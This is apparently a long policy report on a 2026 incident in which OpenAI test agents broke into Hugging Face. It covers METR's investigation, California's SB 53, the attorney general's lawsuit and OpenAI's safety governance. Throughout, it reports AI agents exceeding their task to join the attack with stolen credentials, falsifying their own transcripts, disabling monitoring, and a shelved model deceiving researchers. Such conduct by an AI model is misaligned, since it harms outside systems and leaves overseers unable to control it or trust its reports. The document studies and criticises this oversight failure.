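The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them a small selection: about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and some 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board the agents had used. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day of the visit, the full set of 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

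On 3 August, METR's investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They offered to proceed without it if they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the full set would take substantial extra time. It also invited the investigators back for two days to learn how it had compiled the data they already had.

During that visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. They had the whole message board, so they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, they would find every agent. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators identified who wrote only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated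 that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators reported the problem as a limitation in their draft of 7 August. On 12 August OpenAI invited them back for a third visit, during which it provided about 1,200 transcripts. It had chosen the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, but it selected these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

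This test is the best evidence that OpenAI did not steer the findings by withholding transcripts. It is limited because OpenAI also supplied the message board, and a small share of the agents' communication took place elsewhere. The investigators also had to accept OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had. They could still quantify what was missing, which outsiders working from a company's selection can rarely do.

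The additional data changed the report considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. After the third, they could reconstruct the agents' large joint projects in order, and they discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The investigators had no power to demand this data, but they could tell readers how little they had seen, and OpenAI evidently preferred to show them more.

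The three investigators had the transcripts but could not read them all themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. They delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken their findings.

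The analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a misleading description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They tried to check important claims by hand. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have finished the work by hand in the time they had.

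### Drafting, redaction and future access

OpenAI gave feedback on the drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. It had agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost all the evidence about this incident was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have removed most of the report.

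OpenAI used the right more sparingly than that. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and some details of the investigators' methods. The public report marks many of these cuts where they occur. According to the report's redaction summary statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

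OpenAI commented on more than secrets, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Editors and expert reviewers often ask for such changes, but a company has a different interest in the tone of a report about itself, and readers cannot compare the drafts to see what changed.

METR depends on good relationships with developers and does not want to punish a company for voluntarily sharing information about an incident. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They disclosed that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

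Their concern was partly for the public. If developers stopped inviting outsiders, the public would have to rely on company reports alone, because no law gave METR another means of access. But a wish to protect future investigations, like a wish to protect METR's own access, favours milder wording and fewer arguments over redactions. The investigators did not identify the passages that these considerations affected, so readers cannot correct for them.

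### Payment

METR did not charge OpenAI for the investigation, which is its standard policy for such work. It did accept free credits for OpenAI's models, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth in six days.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier written, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also conceded in that post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

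The $400,000 in credits is a poor measure of OpenAI's influence. The investigators used them to analyse OpenAI's own data, and could not have finished the analysis in the time available without them. METR has a more lasting dependence on the free tokens that several developers give it for general research and engineering. A company offended by a report could withdraw those tokens and access to its unreleased models, which would harm much more of METR's work than a single project.

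### Whether the August investigation was independent

Critics objected to the word "independent" soon after the report came out. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to only seven questions and kept the right to redact. It could also decline to invite METR next time. Some readers argued that no other industry would call this an independent investigation, and that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of one without the scrutiny. They praised the investigators but criticized the terms.

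Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, extended the objection to METR itself. The essay concerns Anthropic's plan to place METR staff inside the company, but much of it applies equally to OpenAI. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

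METR's answer is partly that it has never claimed to do what an accountant does. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. For the August work, the investigators noted that OpenAI had voluntarily brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions openly, and supplied more data on request. They considered this an excellent precedent for later investigations. However, they did call their work "independent", including in the title.

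The report's content counts in METR's favour, because a company with full control over the text would be very unlikely to have published it. It describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joining the attack on Hugging Face, many knowing that the attack was outside their task. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) found that OpenAI's technical report mostly confirmed known facts and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The blogger then read the METR report, found it far more revealing and was astonished by it.

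The investigators seem to have been independent in what they concluded about the agents. They obtained the data they needed, tested how complete it was, and published findings that embarrassed the company. But nobody independent examined OpenAI's conduct. METR had proposed that investigators should judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before both reports came out on 26 August, and it was not their job to confirm its claims. Many people will have understood their work as an "independent investigation of the incident", which overstates its scope, and "independent analysis of the agents' behaviour" would be a fair description.

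Even on better terms, the work would not have been an audit, because nobody had agreed on criteria to audit against. Writing in a personal capacity a month later, Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor therefore has to offer a personal judgement, and Cotra would rather see companies publish evidence that others can examine.

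METR's access has nevertheless continued to grow. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR's funding rules satisfy the financial criterion, but operational independence is harder to achieve because METR can study Anthropic's unreleased models only while Anthropic allows it.

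## California's SB 53: a state that receives reports and can sue

California can legally require some of what METR has to negotiate for. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety rules, follow them, and report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident was not serious enough to require a report under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then investigated OpenAI and sued it under much older laws.

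### Who must publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, but the law sets fines only for large ones.

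A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

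A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to outsiders mainly for testing does not count. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the duty would never have applied to that model.

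Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the redacted passages and confirm that they were unimportant, which METR did for the reports it worked on. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt even if it turns out to be wrong.

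### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

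Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are the state's only routine source of information about unreleased models, and the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but gives it no power to inspect a developer, demand further documents or halt a test. In Bovens's terms, the office resembles an ombudsman because it must leave the consequences to someone else, but an ombudsman can usually ask questions. The public will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary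 that anonymises and combines the incidents.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is just under 0.2% of a year's revenue.

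### "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident"

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes remote possibilities and dangers that nobody could have predicted. It must also be a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause. This work includes developing, storing and releasing the model, and using it internally.

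The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Harm from separate incidents is not combined. If a model caused $10 million of damage at each of 200 companies in unrelated attacks, none of the attacks would meet the definition, even though the damage would total $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

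The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

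Developers have to report four kinds of event, called critical safety incidents. The table applies each to the break-in at Hugging Face, assuming the models involved were large enough to be frontier models.

| Incident a developer must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
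| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | A cyberattack by agents outside human control, but with no known injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | A clear loss of control, without known injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

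### Why the break-in fell below the threshold

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording makes this easy to defend for the first three kinds of incident, which must involve physical injury or enormous losses. The agents did much of what legislators had worried about, but a break-in at a software company is unlikely to cause either. Even the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for, for cyber defence, was a tenth of the property threshold.

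The provision on deception is harder to dismiss because it can apply even if no one was hurt, as long as the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The agents' misleading description of the malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face would not count, because it deceived Hugging Face and not OpenAI. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which is closer to what the provision covers. But the agents got most of their access by exploiting software flaws and using stolen credentials, and it is unclear under the law whether that is deception.

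The provision also exempts behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, but the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, so the exemption probably does not apply. The last condition, that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk, is more debatable. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered could be evidence that a much more damaging attack is now more likely, or only that this test was badly contained.

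On balance, the state's conclusion is reasonable, but an official who wanted a report from OpenAI could have argued for one under this provision. Perversely, a developer that monitors its models poorly is also less likely to have reportable deception, because the models have less monitoring to deceive. OpenAI's automated monitors of its models' reasoning, for example, did not cover the tests that led to the break-in.

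A report would have added little in this case, because OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, it would have had until 4 August to send the state a short description. The threshold matters more for incidents that a company would prefer not to publicise, since the state may then hear nothing about them.

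In October, OpenAI disclosed an incident that seems to fit the provision on deception better. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company had found agents in internal use that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this would depend on how the agents did it and how much risk the incident revealed. If OpenAI did file a report, the public records exemption would keep it confidential.

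Wiener has called the choice of the narrower law a mistake, according to Pho. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, coming a month after the disclosure and with investigations likely, and stricter rules would also bind its competitors. The request was still a concession, because OpenAI had good reason to argue that the existing law was sufficient.

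### The subpoena

Bonta could investigate without a critical safety incident. In September, his office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the office wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

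SB 53 grants no subpoena power, so Bonta had to use the general powers of his office. Those powers are much stronger than METR's, because a company that resists a subpoena risks a court order. METR's investigators could only ask OpenAI for data and describe what was missing.

The results so far are mixed. The California Attorney General's Office states in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The investigators from METR and Redwood had studied one such episode in depth, but their agreement did not entitle them to a count of the others. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead provided public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.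 OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to share information.

If the figure of 80 is right, it also weakens the defence that a threshold lower than SB 53's would overwhelm a small state office with reports. Several companies reporting at that rate would produce hundreds of reports, many of them minor, and a few specialists could sort through them.

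### The lawsuit

Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, and OpenAI Group PBC, its business. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 doesn't block such suits, because it expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

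The unfair competition claim rests largely on alleged deception. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim is more like one against a factory that pollutes a river. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that they have to pay for protection against it.

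Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state also wants the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. It would take 400 such penalties to match one maximum fine under SB 53, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The order to change practices could matter more than any payment, since the attorney general can seek only fines under SB 53 itself.

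The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim. OpenAI has conceded that its monitoring had gaps and that it should have responded sooner to early warnings, but the state still has to show that specific public statements were misleading when OpenAI made them. For the nuisance claim, the state has to show a danger that a court can still remove, and OpenAI stopped using the research model in July. This may be why the complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

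The complaint is one side's account, and at least one part of it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own responders found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face. They did so very late, but the complaint's version makes OpenAI look even less attentive.

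OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. His first point has some merit, because other developers' models have also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were false. In early December the case was still in its early stages and the state's allegations were unproved.

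### What the state can verify

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check what they claim. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office in July 2025, credits the phrase to a working group of AI experts that Newsom had convened.

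Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. A law that makes companies disclose what they know could produce the evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

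The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have ties to the state government or to AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, had co-led the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic. Another writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The state can easily check whether a company has published a framework that covers all ten topics. Checking whether the company follows it is much harder, because the evidence is inside the company. The state has to rely on the company's summaries, on employees who come forward (SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation), on journalists, or on a subpoena. If a company follows a weak framework, the state has no grounds under SB 53 to object, because the law does not require the framework to be good.

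This also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises to test every model for a month before release can be fined for stopping after three weeks, while one that promises "appropriate testing" faces little risk of a fine. Publication discourages vagueness, since researchers and customers can compare frameworks and criticise an empty one. Companies must also publicly justify any material change. But the pressure to be specific still comes mostly from concern for reputation, as it did before SB 53.

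Whether a developer has violated SB 53 can depend on how its own framework is interpreted. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It considered the framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

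OpenAI may have been right about what it meant by the rule, but it wrote the rule, found it unclear, and settled the question itself by judging what its own model could do. Under SB 53, only the attorney general could have asked a court to decide otherwise, and he would have needed OpenAI's evidence about the model.

In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found that the law matched them only partially or vaguely. It called the law foundational but limited, and questioned whether rules centred on disclosure adequately address catastrophic risk.

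The Hugging Face incident suggests that SB 53 also falls short of its more modest aim of producing evidence. The incident was among the most informative AI failures of the year, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The public learned about it from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, Hugging Face, outside investigators, journalists and a lawsuit. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to strengthen the field of outside evaluation and assessment. They regard SB 53 as a first step, which is fair, but the law still mostly lacks the "verify" half.

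From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so legislators would have to take up lowering the reporting threshold themselves to close the gap the incident exposed.

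## OpenAI's safety staff in autumn 2026: a shelved model and three dismissals

California relies heavily on employees to reveal when a developer ignores its own safety framework. Two events at OpenAI give some idea of how much authority such employees have. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model because of how the model had behaved in safety tests. Three days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff.

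### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. A model that works alone has more chances to do something nobody asked for. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown what the company viewed as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar, summarising the *Journal*'s story, adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

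OpenAI ran these tests itself. Jain explained the decision in public, but it is unclear whether Jain made it, recommended it or only announced it. "The bar" could be a number fixed in advance or a judgement that senior staff reached after reading the results. OpenAI's safety framework helps little here, because its thresholds concern what a model can do, such as break into computer networks. Deception is a tendency, so a model well below every threshold could still lie often. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September, had to meet the same standard.

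The decision still counts in favour of OpenAI's internal testing, which found a serious problem before release and led the company to give up a planned product. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it seems. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the announcement, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers had plenty of new models to use. Few businesses would want to pay for an agent that misleads them and exceeds its instructions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another misbehaving model would also have been very embarrassing. Management and the safety staff probably wanted the same thing, so we learn little from this case about what happens when they disagree. A model that customers badly want but the safety staff consider dangerous would be a much harder test of the staff's authority.

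Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally, and OpenAI never released the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. That is the right aim, but although customers can see whether a model is on sale, they cannot see who is using it inside OpenAI.

In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The delay was short in this case, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out the same month, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

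### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. In the version it published in April 2025, the formal chain has four steps:

1. Staff test a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. They compare the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold needs them during development too.
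2. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Safety staff dominate the first two steps but have no vote in the third. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The recommendation is unsurprising from an institute that campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the third step is the right one to change. The change might achieve less than its supporters hope, because the group's members would still be employees and executives could still choose who serves on it.

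The board committee is the only part of the chain that does not answer to the chief executive, and it was not independent of him at first. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists Sam Altman and several senior staff among the original members. Altman left in September 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. OpenAI announced at the time that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. The committee can use this power only on problems it hears about, and most of what it hears comes from the executives it is supposed to check.

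In 2026 OpenAI began changing its safety rules and the staff who apply them. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Most of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI had just concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said the new measures would generally be stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards, and that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity would remain paused until they met a tougher security standard.

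OpenAI was revising its most important threshold just as a model seemed to reach it, and it released GPT-6 Astra within weeks. There are good reasons to rewrite rules drafted before such models existed, but a company that does so at that moment can fit the rules to the product. SB 53 does not prevent this, though it requires OpenAI to publicly justify any material change.

The Preparedness team, which gave the framework its name, was changing too. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. Both sides agree that different research leaders now handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to Jain. Dylan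 Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

TNW worried that no single team would have a full overview any more. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, since Jain receives reports from all three areas. TNW also gives the argument in favour, which is that warnings can pile up in a central risk team, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice more and get problems fixed more easily. But those specialists may also find it harder to object to a product that their own colleagues are trying to finish. OpenAI had already dissolved two earlier safety teams, one for controlling future superhuman AI and one for preparing for human-level AI, so employees have some reason to doubt that any such team will last.

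TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. Six weeks later the public learned from the *Wall Street Journal*, not from OpenAI, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day, so the new structure had stopped a release.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI's main competitors, executives also make the final decision. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint directors. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that the company create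 an executive risk officer and clarify who has the authority to decide.

The institute's experts gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus. Each grade covers both company structure and whistleblowing, and is based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The grades are a rough guide to which companies look better organised on paper.

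More worryingly, all three companies and Meta have, according to the index, weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic did in the third version of its policy. The companies can reasonably reply that pausing alone might only hand the lead to a less careful developer. But safety staff who wanted to stop a project could once cite a public promise, and now have to persuade executives that stopping is worth the competitive disadvantage. Schuett had predicted this kind of strain.

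### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had worked on whether humans can still understand a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought. He had also been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni tested models for misalignment and worked on the same incident. Wang, a programme manager, had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and helped to run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

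OpenAI wrote in a post on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). According to the Associated Press, the company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

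The researchers gave a much more detailed account on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, they say they acted within the norms of the time. The details differ for each of them:

- **Korbak** wrote on social media that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its internal policies as it went along.
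- **Balesni** had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he did so in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

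The three also deny a rumour that they leaked information about Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site that published an article on 1 September about a technique in the model that raised security concerns. They write that the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that humans cannot monitor. They mention another rumour, about a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

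Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, that it gave information handling as the reason, or that Korbak's job included regular contact with METR. The main disagreement is about OpenAI's policies, which the company calls clear and the letter describes as still taking shape. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule on confidential information but no settled rule on what to tell an investigator it has invited in. The written policy from August and the messages to METR would probably settle the question for Korbak, but neither side has published them.

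OpenAI may have had legitimate grounds for the dismissals. An AI company has to protect its secrets, and an employee with good motives can still break an important rule. Employers often avoid giving details about dismissals, partly for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide. Wang's case has no obvious connection to METR. This fits a general investigation into information handling about as well as it fits a search for pretexts. Balesni believes OpenAI was looking for pretexts, and wrote that it had dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right.

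The effect on the remaining staff is easier to judge. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, and the company denied having abandoned it. The letter identifies the commitment as Altman's promise on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, evaluators will need staff to answer their questions freely, as METR's investigators needed in August. An employee who now holds Korbak's old job and does not know why he lost it has a strong reason to answer narrowly and check every reply with a lawyer. The dismissals could therefore weaken outside scrutiny even if METR's formal terms stay the same.

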